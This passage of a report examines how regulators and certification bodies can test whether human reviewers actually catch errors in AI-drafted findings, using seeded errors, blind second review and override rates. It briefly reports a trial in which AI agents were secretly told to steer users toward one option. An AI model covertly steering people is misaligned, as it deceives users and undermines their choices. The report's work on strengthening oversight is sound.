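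With so few findings, d′ is also uncertain. The 95% interval for A runs from about 1.4 to 2.9, so the test doesn't show that A is more discerning than B. An agency also can't tell from d′ alone which of the two to prefer. B lets two errors through instead of four but raises 16 more unnecessary objections, which may be worthwhile for a pacemaker.

False alarms matter more when errors are rarer. A fifth of the findings in the test are wrong, but at the 3.2% error rate from the study of heart guidelines, 1,000 findings would contain only 32 errors. Reviewer A would catch about 26 of them but reject about 97 correct findings, so roughly four in five of A's objections would be mistaken. In practice, A would probably become more reluctant to object. If reviewers become more cautious but not clearly less discerning, like the people in the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, d′ from a test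 will predict their everyday work better than the catch rate.

Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate d′ for the screeners because their system didn't distinguish false alarms from bags that screeners had rightly stopped for other reasons, such as large bottles of liquid. In a regulatory test, too, an "incorrect" objection may turn out to be a real problem the examiners overlooked, so somebody should read the objections before counting them.

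A reviewer may also decline to decide. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes mock cases in which examiners at a forensic laboratory in Houston compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite answer. The error rate is zero if those answers are acceptable and 43% if they count as misses. Some of the items were deliberately of poor quality, so caution was often right.

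The test should score referrals to a specialist separately from successes and failures, because counting them all as failures would punish reviewers for knowing their limits, and counting them all as successes would reward reviewers who never decide anything.

### Comparing scores with and without AI

Suppose a file has 20 known problems, and the AI's draft reports 14 of them. A reviewer who found 12 of 20 problems in a similar file without AI now finds 15 with it. The reviewer's score has risen from 60% to 75%, but anyone who copied the draft would have scored 70%. The reviewer found only one of the six problems that the AI missed. At the unaided rate of 60%, we would expect three or four.

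In this example, the AI improved the review, but the reviewer did little to correct the AI. An aided score alone would not show this, and an unaided score alone would overstate how good a safeguard the reviewer is in practice. Examiners need both scores, plus a separate score for the problems the AI missed. They should also check how many of those six problems other reviewers find without AI, since problems that are hard for the software may be hard for people too.

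Comparing the two scores also helps in choosing a remedy. A reviewer who does well without AI but badly with it knows the subject but relies too much on the AI's draft, and recording a judgement before reading the draft may help. A reviewer who does well only with AI needs training in the subject, or shouldn't be the person who checks the AI.

Reviewers can't assess the same file twice with a fresh mind, so half should assess file A with AI and file B without it, and the other half the reverse. This keeps a difference between the files from being mistaken for an effect of the AI. Even then, finding 16 of 20 errors without AI and 12 of 20 with it would prove little about one reviewer, because the 95% interval for the 20-percentage-point difference runs from about −8 to 48. If ten reviewers showed the same overall difference across 200 errors in each condition, the interval would shrink to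 roughly 11 to 29 points, or somewhat wider if the reviewers differ a lot.

### Blind second review

One way to test a reviewer on a real file, without planting errors, is to compare their conclusion with that of a second reviewer who has seen neither the AI's draft nor the first reviewer's conclusion. The Houston laboratory uses this method in its firearms section. The second examiner there usually sees the first one's notes, but in a blind verification the managers hide them, and the two examiners discuss their results only after a manager has reviewed both (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*).

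The method measures agreement, which can be high even when reviewers are inattentive. Two reviewers who each object to a random 5% of findings will agree on about 90% of the findings simply because neither objects to them. An agency should therefore check how much the reviewers' objections overlap.

The overlap can also indicate how many problems both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer lists 12 real problems and the other lists 10, with 8 in common. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the first one's problems, so the 10 on the second list are probably about two-thirds of all the problems, which puts the total at about 15. Together the reviewers found 14, so both probably missed about one. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

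The estimate is too optimistic if both reviewers tend to miss the same things. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, describes a classic experiment in which people independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Two engineers from the same department may likewise both forget to ask about vibration.

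### A judgement recorded before the AI's output

Recording a conclusion before reading the AI's draft reduces anchoring. It also gives the agency a record of the reviewer's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision for each finding. The agency can then count how often the reviewer corrected their own mistake after seeing the AI's answer and how often they abandoned a correct judgement.

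The agency can tell which changes were improvements only if it knows the right answer, either because it seeded the error or because experts examined the disagreements. Examining only disagreements misses the cases in which the reviewer and the AI agreed on a wrong answer.

Reviewers can also undermine the method without meaning to. Someone who expects to see the AI's answer in a minute may write "no concerns" and put off thinking carefully until then, so the first judgement understates their ability. A reviewer may also have seen the AI's summary earlier, in which case the first judgement isn't independent. The record is more informative if it includes a reason and the page that supports it, and if the software shows that the reviewer had opened the file but not the AI's draft.

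### Oral defence of a finding

An examiner can also ask the reviewer to defend a finding in conversation, with the file open and the AI off. Questions that change the facts are especially useful. In the sterile instrument example, the examiner might change the storage temperature on the label and ask for the new shelf life. A reviewer who understands accelerated ageing can work this out, but one who has only read the AI's explanation may be able to repeat it without being able to apply it to the new temperature.

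This tests whether the reviewer understands the reasoning, but not whether they would have noticed an error without being asked, because the examiner's question already points to the shelf life. A reviewer who knows which finding will come up can learn the argument the evening before, so the examiner should choose the finding on the day.

Articulate reviewers have an advantage, and their confidence can mislead the examiner. In experiments reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who checked AI agents' work with a new interface found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Examiners can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on the points a good answer must contain and scoring each answer separately. They can also include a wrong finding among those the reviewer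 has to defend, and treat a fluent defence of it as a clear warning sign.

### Override rates

The cheapest measure is the override rate, the share of the AI's findings that the reviewer changes or rejects. Software can record it automatically, but the number is hard to interpret. Each of these invented reviewers overrides 9 of 1,000 findings:

| Situation | AI errors | Errors caught | Correct findings overridden | Errors remaining |
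|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, attentive reviewer | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Worse tool, inattentive reviewer | 30 | 9 | 0 | 21 |
| Good tool, confused reviewer | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

An override rate of 0.9% is consistent with either 1 remaining error or 21. To interpret the rate, an agency needs an independent estimate of the AI's error rate and must check whether the overrides were justified.

Ghanem proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing". This claim is too strong for short periods. If the AI is wrong in 1% of its findings, a reviewer who catches 90% of its errors still has about a 40% chance of correcting nothing in 100 findings. Over 400 findings, the chance falls below 3%, and a manager would have good reason to question a reviewer who had corrected nothing.

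A target for overrides would make things worse, because reviewers who had to reject at least 2% of findings could easily meet it by rewording harmless sentences. Even without a target, the agency should distinguish changes of substance from changes of style.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, suggest a more informative version for people who authorise important decisions at AI companies: the share of deliberately flawed proposals that they override. Because the examiners know that each of these proposals is bad, a low share can't be explained by the tool having made good proposals. Pistillo and colleagues point out that these companies have tested their automated monitors with planted failures, but that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors.

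They also cite a trial in which researchers secretly told people's AI agents to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show how far the agents swayed them, since some would have chosen the same option anyway. Here too, the choices need to be compared with ones made without an agent.

### The indicators in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* and VITAL

Ghanem sets out conditions such as competence, time and vigilance, and indicators that an organisation could track continuously to check them. The paper reports no new experiment. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a framework for validating AI agents in drug development. It treats human review as a control that may fail and so must be tested like any other part of the system.

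| Indicator | Source | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded errors without AI | Ghanem | A medical journal tested peer reviewers this way; airports do something similar |
| Catch rate on seeded errors during normal work, over time | Ghanem | Routine at airports |
| Share of decisions with a judgement recorded before the AI's verdict, and the rate of disagreement | Ghanem | Researchers have tested the recording step, but Ghanem reports no use as an indicator |
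| Review time compared with the time available | Ghanem | No trial reported |
| Override rate compared with the AI's error rate | Ghanem | No trial reported |
| Miss rate on the AI's own errors compared with that on seeded errors | Ghanem | Researchers have made related measurements on AI models, but not on reviewers |
| Number of overrides, edits, abandoned outputs, rejected recommendations and escalations | Burugupalli and colleagues | Applied on paper only |

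The comparison of miss rates is the most original of these. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of the errors that examiners seeded independently of the AI, but 40% of the errors the AI made itself. Ghanem's "coincident-failure ratio" is 0.4/0.2 = 2. A ratio above one means the AI tends to make the kind of error this reviewer overlooks, so a test that used only seeded errors would overstate how well the reviewer catches the AI's own. Ghanem expects the ratio to be higher when reviewers see the AI's verdict before they form their own, but nobody has tested this directly.

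To calculate the ratio, somebody must first find the AI's errors. Everyone may miss the hardest ones, which would leave them out of the calculation and make the ratio look better than it is. The ratio also applies to only one combination of reviewer and model, so Ghanem recommends measuring it again whenever the model changes.

Burugupalli and colleagues regard oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation may be unable to tell that the AI failed to retrieve a document several steps earlier. Examiners could therefore seed another kind of error by removing a relevant report from the AI's search results, then check whether the reviewer notices the omission. If no reviewer does, the problem may be what the screen shows them.

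The framework has been applied to four uses, two of them based on real systems at the drug company AstraZeneca. A planned evaluation would cover three to five systems over 12 to 18 months. The main measures under consideration are whether assessors agree on the level of risk, how long validation takes, and what share of known AI failures is detected. The share of errors a reviewer catches is not among them, so even a successful evaluation might not show whether the indicators identify inattentive reviewers.

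### Unrealistic errors and recognised tests

A seeded error is useful only if it resembles the errors that reviewers face. An examiner who changes 55 °C to 555 °C learns little. Realistic examples can come from a library of errors that the AI made in earlier reviews. But the library will contain only errors that somebody caught, so they will be easier to catch than the ones reviewers face. The agency can partly correct this by adding errors that came to light later, such as in blind second reviews or after a product failed.

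Reviewers who recognise a test usually try harder. Hundl and colleagues describe a 1977 national study in which forensic laboratories made more errors on samples they thought were ordinary casework than on declared tests. Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with seeded flaws probably overstate how well reviewers detect flaws in real work.

The Houston laboratory shows that mock cases can be disguised as real ones. From 2015 to 2018, its quality division submitted 973 mock cases in six fields, using invented names, dates and addresses and the same packaging as the police. Analysts recognised only 51. In the firearms section, mock cases make up about 5% of the workload, or one a month.

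A regulatory file is harder to fake than a bag of bullets because it may run to thousands of pages, and the reviewer may have known the manufacturer for years. A planted number may also contradict a table elsewhere in the file, so that the reviewer notices the inconsistency instead of the intended error. An error is easier to disguise in an AI's draft, because reviewers expect a new draft for each file and have no earlier version to compare it with.

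Ghanem advises organisations to keep their test material secret and replace it regularly. They can still tell reviewers that tests take place. The airport screeners knew that the system was monitoring them and still missed some of the threats.

### Keeping seeded errors out of real decisions

A seeded error that nobody removes may cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. Airports limit this risk by telling screeners within moments that a projected image was fake. But a reviewer may work on a file for months, and in that time may use a seeded figure in other calculations or ask the manufacturer about a problem that doesn't exist.

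The Houston laboratory controls the risk by separating its mock cases from official databases. Its quality division registers staff fingerprints under false names in the local database only. It also uses only property and nonviolent crimes for these cases, because examiners don't search state or national databases for those. The laboratory keeps staff DNA profiles in a separate internal database so that they stay out of the national system.

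A regulator should probably never alter an applicant's evidence in a live file. Examiners can instead plant errors in a copy of the AI's draft and keep a list of them that the reviewer can't see. The software should then block any letter to the applicant and any final decision until someone outside the review team has used the list to remove every planted error. After that, the reviewer needs to recheck each conclusion that depended on a planted error, whether or not they caught the error.

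No procedure for removing seeded errors is perfect. If 50 reviewers each get 20 seeded errors a year and removal fails once in a thousand times, one error a year will, on average, reach a real decision. For errors that could injure someone, an agency can instead use files it has already decided, change the names and dates, and put them in the queue as new applications, so that no product's approval depends on the review.

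## How certification and accreditation bodies can verify competence

A reviewer needs their employer's authorisation, not just a good test score, to review a pacemaker. Somebody else makes the certification decision, and an outside authority checks the employer. These checks predate AI-assisted review, but each could take account of how well reviewers judge machine-generated findings.

### The chain of checks

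European notified bodies work under the most detailed version of this system. The Notified Body Operations Group's *Guidance on the Information Required for Conformity assessment bodies’ Personnel* (2017) describes how they authorise each staff member for a role, such as product reviewer, and for codes that represent types of device or technology. Notified bodies should review their overall competence every year and, ideally, each person's at least every three years.

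NBOG wants the criteria for keeping an authorisation to be objective. Its two examples are a minimum number of reviews per code in a certain period and a successful supervised review per code every three years. A reviewer could meet the first by approving AI drafts. In the second, someone checks the quality of the work, so it is the better place to add a test done without AI.

According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, a notified body may count experience a reviewer gained at another notified body, but it has to issue its own authorisation. The same principle could sensibly apply to a reviewer whose employer introduces a new AI tool.

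After the product reviewer finishes, a final reviewer checks that the reports and supporting documents are complete and sufficient, and a decision-maker relies on that review. NBOG expects the final reviewer and the decision-maker to have broader but less specific technical knowledge than the product reviewer, so they are more likely to notice a missing report than a wrong inference.

The next check comes from the national authority that designated the notified body. Under Article 44 of the Medical Device Regulation, reproduced online in Advisera's *Monitoring and re-assessment of notified bodies*, the authority must audit the notified body on site at least once a year and may also arrive unannounced. It must also observe the notified body's auditors working in manufacturers' facilities. The article doesn't require anyone to observe a product reviewer reading a technical file, although AI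 is likely to have the most influence there.

The authority checks files by sampling. Under Article 45, which appears in Advisera's *Review of notified body assessment of technical documentation and clinical evaluation documentation*, it selects some of the notified body's assessments and compares their conclusions with the evidence in the manufacturer's own documents. This can expose a wrong finding that everyone inside the notified body accepted.

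A small sample of files can easily miss a problem. If one file in 20 contained a serious overlooked error, a random sample of ten would miss all such files about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A finished file also contains only the errors the reviewer missed. If the notified body kept the AI's original draft, the authority could also count the errors the reviewer corrected and begin to estimate the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches.

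Full re-assessments of a notified body are much rarer. Article 44 originally scheduled one after three years and then every fourth year, but RegDesk reports that guidance now recommends one every five years. A vendor may replace its model many times in that period. Notified bodies have 15 days to report changes that could affect their compliance, but the article doesn't mention AI, so they have to judge whether a new tool counts as such a change.

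### What UKAS and DAkkS ask for

Accreditation bodies have been more explicit about new tools. UKAS published a bulletin on AI in June 2025 and a joint bulletin with its German counterpart, DAkkS, in March 2026. UKAS's covering note, *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), recommends the 2025 bulletin to quality and technical managers, because it follows the structure of the accreditation standards, and the joint bulletin to senior leaders. Both bulletins explain how existing standards apply to AI without adding requirements, so an assessor who objects to a certification body's practice has to base the objection on the standard itself.

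Both bulletins remind certification bodies to notify their accreditation body when they adopt AI, which DAkkS calls a "significant change". Under the joint bulletin, the notification must at least describe the system, its purpose, its training data and how it works, and state where in the assessment the organisation uses it and how far the organisation relies on its output. The accreditation body can then decide whether to carry out extra assessments. This minimum does not cover the reviewers' performance, so the accreditation body has to ask for that separately.

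The June bulletin is more specific about staff. It says certification bodies should ensure that people who use AI can "recognise and evaluate the significance of any unexpected outputs", and should have access to technical experts, who may be external, for outputs that staff can't explain. This helps with strange outputs, but the errors most likely to survive a review look normal, such as a design pressure of 55 psig where the right figure is 54. The joint bulletin improves on this wording by asking for staff who can detect system errors or anomalies, and by asking certification bodies to expand their competence criteria and training accordingly.

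UKAS also expects certification bodies to monitor the performance of everyone who uses AI and to be able to show that the monitoring works. A manager who monitors reviewers by reading their reports would find it hard to show that this detects careless checking. Seeded errors would provide direct evidence. UKAS doesn't ask for them, but an assessor could reasonably ask a manager who doesn't use them for other evidence that the monitoring works.

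UKAS's advice on over-reliance is weaker. It treats over-reliance as a form of bias that certification bodies should manage through their risk assessments, and suggests regular audits and monitoring, training, and keeping a human in the loop. The suggestion to keep a human in the loop is circular, because that human is the person who may rely too much on the AI.

The June bulletin contains far more detail on checking the software. A certification body should validate it before use, and again if a change affects the original validation. It should record its monitoring results so that trends are visible, use statistics where practical, and withdraw a tool that gives questionable results. It should then work out whether earlier certificates were affected and, if necessary, tell clients and recall the work. A certification body could apply most of these rules to its reviewers with little rewording.

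Clients should be able to complain about AI output, and someone not previously involved should decide the complaint. These complaints will probably reveal wrong objections more often than wrong approvals, since a manufacturer has little reason to complain that a reviewer overlooked a defect. UKAS wants the same process to cover whistleblowers, who may be more likely to report that colleagues sign drafts without reading them.

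The joint bulletin also keeps the final decision with people, as current accreditation rules require.

George Anastasopoulos, a manager at the US accreditation body PJLA, argues in *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Conformity Assessment* (2026) that conformity assessment standards already govern AI adequately through their general requirements on competence, oversight and valid results, and that new standards add detail where needed. A draft standard for inspection bodies, for example, would have them define which AI-generated data they accept as evidence. Anastasopoulos is right that assessors already have the authority to ask difficult questions. But a requirement for "competence" gives them little to check against until somebody specifies how many errors a competent reviewer should find.

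### Clause 6.5 of ISO/IEC 17024:2026

The international standard ISO/IEC 17024 applies to organisations that certify people, such as welders or auditors. The foreword to the third edition (ISO, 2026) lists new requirements for AI in clause 6.5 among the main changes. The clause is openly available in a 2025 draft, but the published wording may differ.

The ISO (2025) draft requires a certifier that uses AI in any part of the certification process to verify and monitor the system, have subject experts validate its outcomes, and have competent staff oversee it. The certifier must also demonstrate that its use of AI is valid, reliable and fair. If candidates communicate with an AI, the certifier must tell them and have them acknowledge it.

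The clause applies when a certifier uses AI, for example to mark a welder's examination. It doesn't cover whether the welder, or a regulatory reviewer, can use AI competently. The examples in Anastasopoulos's slides, *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons* (2026), are automatic scoring, facial recognition, remote monitoring, writing examination questions and detecting cheating.

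Certifiers also have to work out for themselves how to comply. ANSI's *How NIST AI Framework Can be Used for ISO/IEC 17024 Compliance*, which came out before the revision was published, explained that the revised standard would set out what certifiers must achieve but not how. Two of the listed audience questions at ANAB's webinar *AI and the Revised ISO/IEC 17024* were about how to document evidence of human oversight. ANAB is a US accreditation body, so the people asking will probably soon have to produce this evidence.

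There is little experience with the new edition of ISO/IEC 17024 so far. The *ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Transition Policy* (2026) of IAS, another accreditation body, applies it to all initial assessments from 1 September 2026. Melconian (2026), who heads a company that sells AI services to certifiers, reports in the article *ISO/IEC 17024:2026* that ANAB will start assessing its existing clients against the new edition in October 2027 and gives them until 31 March 2029 to complete the change.

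### Whether a personal certificate could cover AI-assisted review

The rest of ISO/IEC 17024 is more relevant to reviewers than clause 6.5 because it provides a procedure for testing people in almost any job, which could include AI-assisted review. Under the 2025 draft, the certifier first analyses the job to identify its tasks and the competence each requires, then designs an examination to match. Different versions of the examination must be comparable in content and difficulty. The certifier must also prevent candidates from using unauthorised aids, which would include AI in the unaided part of a reviewer's examination.

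Certification and accreditation bodies need to supervise competence tests. *AI Risks in Conformity Assessment Implementation* (Anastasopoulos, 2026) describes people using AI to write examination answers for training courses and replies to accreditation findings. These texts often contained incorrect references to ISO standards, which some candidates apparently failed to check. An unsupervised test would therefore have measured the AI's knowledge instead of the candidates'.

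The draft also requires certifiers to consider changes in technology and the risks from an incompetent person, where relevant, when they decide how often people must renew their certificates. If a certifier adds a requirement that needs extra assessment, it must publish how it will verify that existing certificate holders meet it.

An outside examination would have several advantages. The examiner would have no staffing reason to pass a candidate, several employers could share the cost of writing good test files, and a reviewer could take the certificate to a new job. There is also some demand for the knowledge. *Use of AI in third-party certification processes*, published by CQI, a professional body for quality managers, says auditors should understand the strengths and weaknesses of AI tools, as they would for any other audit technique.

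A personal certificate wouldn't show that a reviewer knows the current version of an employer's tool, or that they still check carefully when they are busy. In narrow specialities there may also be too few candidates to justify an examination, since some notified bodies have only one or two people for a device code. A certificate would therefore work best for skills that apply across employers, such as tracing evidence and recognising common AI errors. The employer would still have to authorise the reviewer for a particular subject, task and tool.

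### A possible programme

The following programme combines existing authorisation rules, the accreditation bodies' advice, and methods from laboratories, airports and research. No standard prescribes it, and no organisation appears to run all of it.

Reviewers would begin with an entry test in which they assess one file without AI and a comparable one with an AI draft. Examiners would score how many errors each reviewer finds, how many correct findings they reject, and how many problems they catch that the AI missed. The test's main purpose would be to identify people who clearly aren't ready. Borderline candidates would work under supervision and take another version of the test later. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 17024 bars anyone who trained or examined a candidate from deciding whether to certify them. A similar rule could also exclude the candidate's line manager, who may be short of staff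 and tempted to pass a weak reviewer.

The employer would then authorise the reviewer for specific combinations of task and tool. For a reviewer of sterile instruments, the authorisation might look like this:

| Task | Tool | Authorisation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Search tool, current version | May use the output | Noticed sections that had a heading but no content |
| Shelf-life finding | Drafting tool, current version | May use the draft after recording a conclusion | Passed with and without AI |
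| Shelf-life finding | Drafting tool, new version | Must work without it | Hasn't taken the new test |
| Assessment of device software | Any | Must refer it to a colleague | Lacks the subject knowledge |

NBOG's system already covers the role and the type of device, so a notified body would only have to add the tool and the permitted use. The reviewer in the table can keep working when the vendor releases a new version, since the authorisation to review shelf life doesn't depend on the software.

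To keep the authorisation, the reviewer would regularly assess files without AI and get feedback from an experienced colleague. Someone outside the team should select these files at random, because reviewers who choose their own may pick the easy ones.

Fully retesting reviewers after every software update would be impractical because vendors change their products often. The employer could first run the new version on a fixed set of old files and compare its errors with those of the previous version. If the errors are similar, a short briefing may be enough. If the new version makes different mistakes, such as confusing columns in tables that the old version could not read, a few reviewers would take a test that contains such errors. The rest would take it if those few did noticeably worse than before. The employer should also make this comparison when the tool gets a new data source, standing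 instruction or use, because each can change the output even if the model stays the same.

Missing a single seeded error shouldn't lead to suspension, because good reviewers will sometimes miss one. Reasonable grounds for suspension would be a very poor result, such as finding only 5 of 20 errors, a serious oversight in a real file, repeated approval of findings without opening the sources, or too little unaided work in the past year. The employer should withdraw only the part of the authorisation that is in doubt. A reviewer who does well without AI but accepts its mistakes could continue to review files without it, while one who does badly without AI would need supervision whichever tools they use.

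The employer would also have to re-examine a sample of the suspended reviewer's recent files, much as UKAS expects after a software fault. If the sample contained serious errors, the employer would have to check more files and possibly certificates already in use. This may be expensive, and it gives managers a reason not to look too closely at a reviewer's results. Someone outside the review department should therefore have the power to order the re-examination.

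An outside assessor can check all this only if the employer keeps suitable records. For each important finding, the records would include the AI's original draft, the version of the tool, the documents it retrieved, the reviewer's first conclusion, and the reasons for any change. For each reviewer, they would include test results with the number of errors behind every percentage, work done without AI, and any suspension. Notified bodies could add the reviewer records to an existing form, NBOG's *Review of qualification for the authorisation of personnel* (2017), which they complete when they first authorise someone and whenever they review the person's qualifications. The designating authority may inspect the personnel file.

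Records can look convincing even if the work behind them was poor, so the assessor should also choose a recent finding and ask the reviewer to defend it with the AI off. The assessor could bring a test file too, since the employer can't coach its staff on errors it has never seen. Melconian points out that an organisation can't produce a year of monitoring evidence in the week before an assessment. An employer that wants to show a trend in its catch rate would have to start measuring well in advance.

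### What certification bodies do now

No certification or accreditation body appears to have published data on how often reviewers who work with AI catch errors. Public policies tend to focus on the AI system. For example, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) of TQCSI, an Australian certification body, commits the company to monitoring "AI performance" against objectives in its management meetings but doesn't mention testing its auditors. A one-page policy is weak evidence of the company's practice, and other bodies may run tests without publishing them.

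The parts of the programme already exist separately. Notified bodies authorise people by role and device, and assess some of their work under supervision. The forensic laboratory in Houston disguises tests as ordinary cases, and European airports require extra training for screeners with low scores. UKAS plans to add case studies to the joint bulletin during the year after its publication, and has invited organisations that use AI to take part. A case study that included reviewers' results as well as the software's would give other certification bodies an example to follow.

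### Too few reviewers and too little money

Notified bodies are already short of specialists. If the only authorised reviewer for a device code fails a test, the notified body has to find a replacement quickly or stop accepting those devices. An examiner who knows this may be inclined to pass the reviewer. Agreements to borrow reviewers from other notified bodies would reduce this pressure, although the borrowing body would have to authorise the reviewer and check for conflicts of interest.

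Team-NB, the notified bodies' trade association, has warned that the EU's AI Act may require many more specialists if the qualification rules become too detailed (Taylor, 2025, *Notified bodies highlight issue that could 'massively hinder' AI regulation*). It also asked officials to consider compensating notified bodies for their rising costs. Team-NB has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but its staffing concern still matters here because a testing programme would take time from the same specialists.

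In a hypothetical body with 40 reviewers, each works 220 days a year and spends two of them on tests, and specialists need 30 days to prepare the files. Testing would then take 110 of 8,800 working days, or 1.25%. Doing one file in ten without AI would take more time than the tests. If the tool saved 21.2% of the time per assessment, as the vendor Conformo.ai advertises, this practice would reduce the average saving to about 19%. A large notified body could do both and still save considerable time.

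A body with three reviewers would spend a larger share of its time on testing because it would need the same 30 days to prepare the files. The tests would take 36 of its 660 working days, or about 5.5%. Small bodies could share test files through an association, but the more people use a file, the sooner its errors become known, so they would need a large collection of files and would have to replace them regularly. This is another reason to leave part of the testing to an outside examiner.

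### Clients who pay the certifier

Manufacturers choose their notified body and pay its fees. They can easily compare prices and waiting times, but they can't see how many errors each body's reviewers catch, and some may not want a reviewer who catches more. A notified body that tests its staff thoroughly therefore bears a cost that its clients don't notice. Al-Faruque reports that Vollebregt, speaking at the Lisbon conference, described people having to do more and more in less and less time. Under those conditions, the pressure to skip the tests would be considerable.

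European law forbids notified bodies to link assessors' pay to the results of their assessments. The Medical Device Coordination Group interprets the ban broadly and warns that even a bonus for general objectives can be a problem if it correlates indirectly with the average result. A bonus for finishing more files might well correlate in this way, because approving an AI draft usually takes less time than disputing it. Authorities that inspect pay contracts could look for such bonuses.

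Even with the ban, a notified body still has an interest in keeping its clients. A common minimum standard would help more, because a notified body wouldn't lose business by testing if its competitors had to test too. The designating authorities could also set the test themselves and compare results across notified bodies. Publishing a league table would be risky while the tests are short, since much of the difference between two bodies could be due to chance.

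### Whether the assessors have the skills

Accreditation bodies and national authorities have to recruit from the same small group of specialists. An assessor who knows management systems can confirm that a certification body has a test, a pass mark and complete records, but needs someone who knows the product to judge whether the seeded errors are realistic. Article 45 requires authorities to use appropriate expertise when they review files, and an accreditation body could likewise hire an outside expert for a day to attempt the test and check its answer key.

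Authorities may soon depend on AI themselves. Vollebregt knew of at least three national authorities with projects to use it in market surveillance, the checking of products already on sale. If an authority used the same model as the notified body to examine a sampled file, both might miss the same omission. The authority's staff should therefore read at least some of the sampled files before they consult any AI.

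The principles in UKAS's June bulletin apply to its own assessments as well as to the organisations it accredits. UKAS could therefore begin by testing its own assessors on a file with seeded errors, which would also teach them what to look for in a certification body's test.
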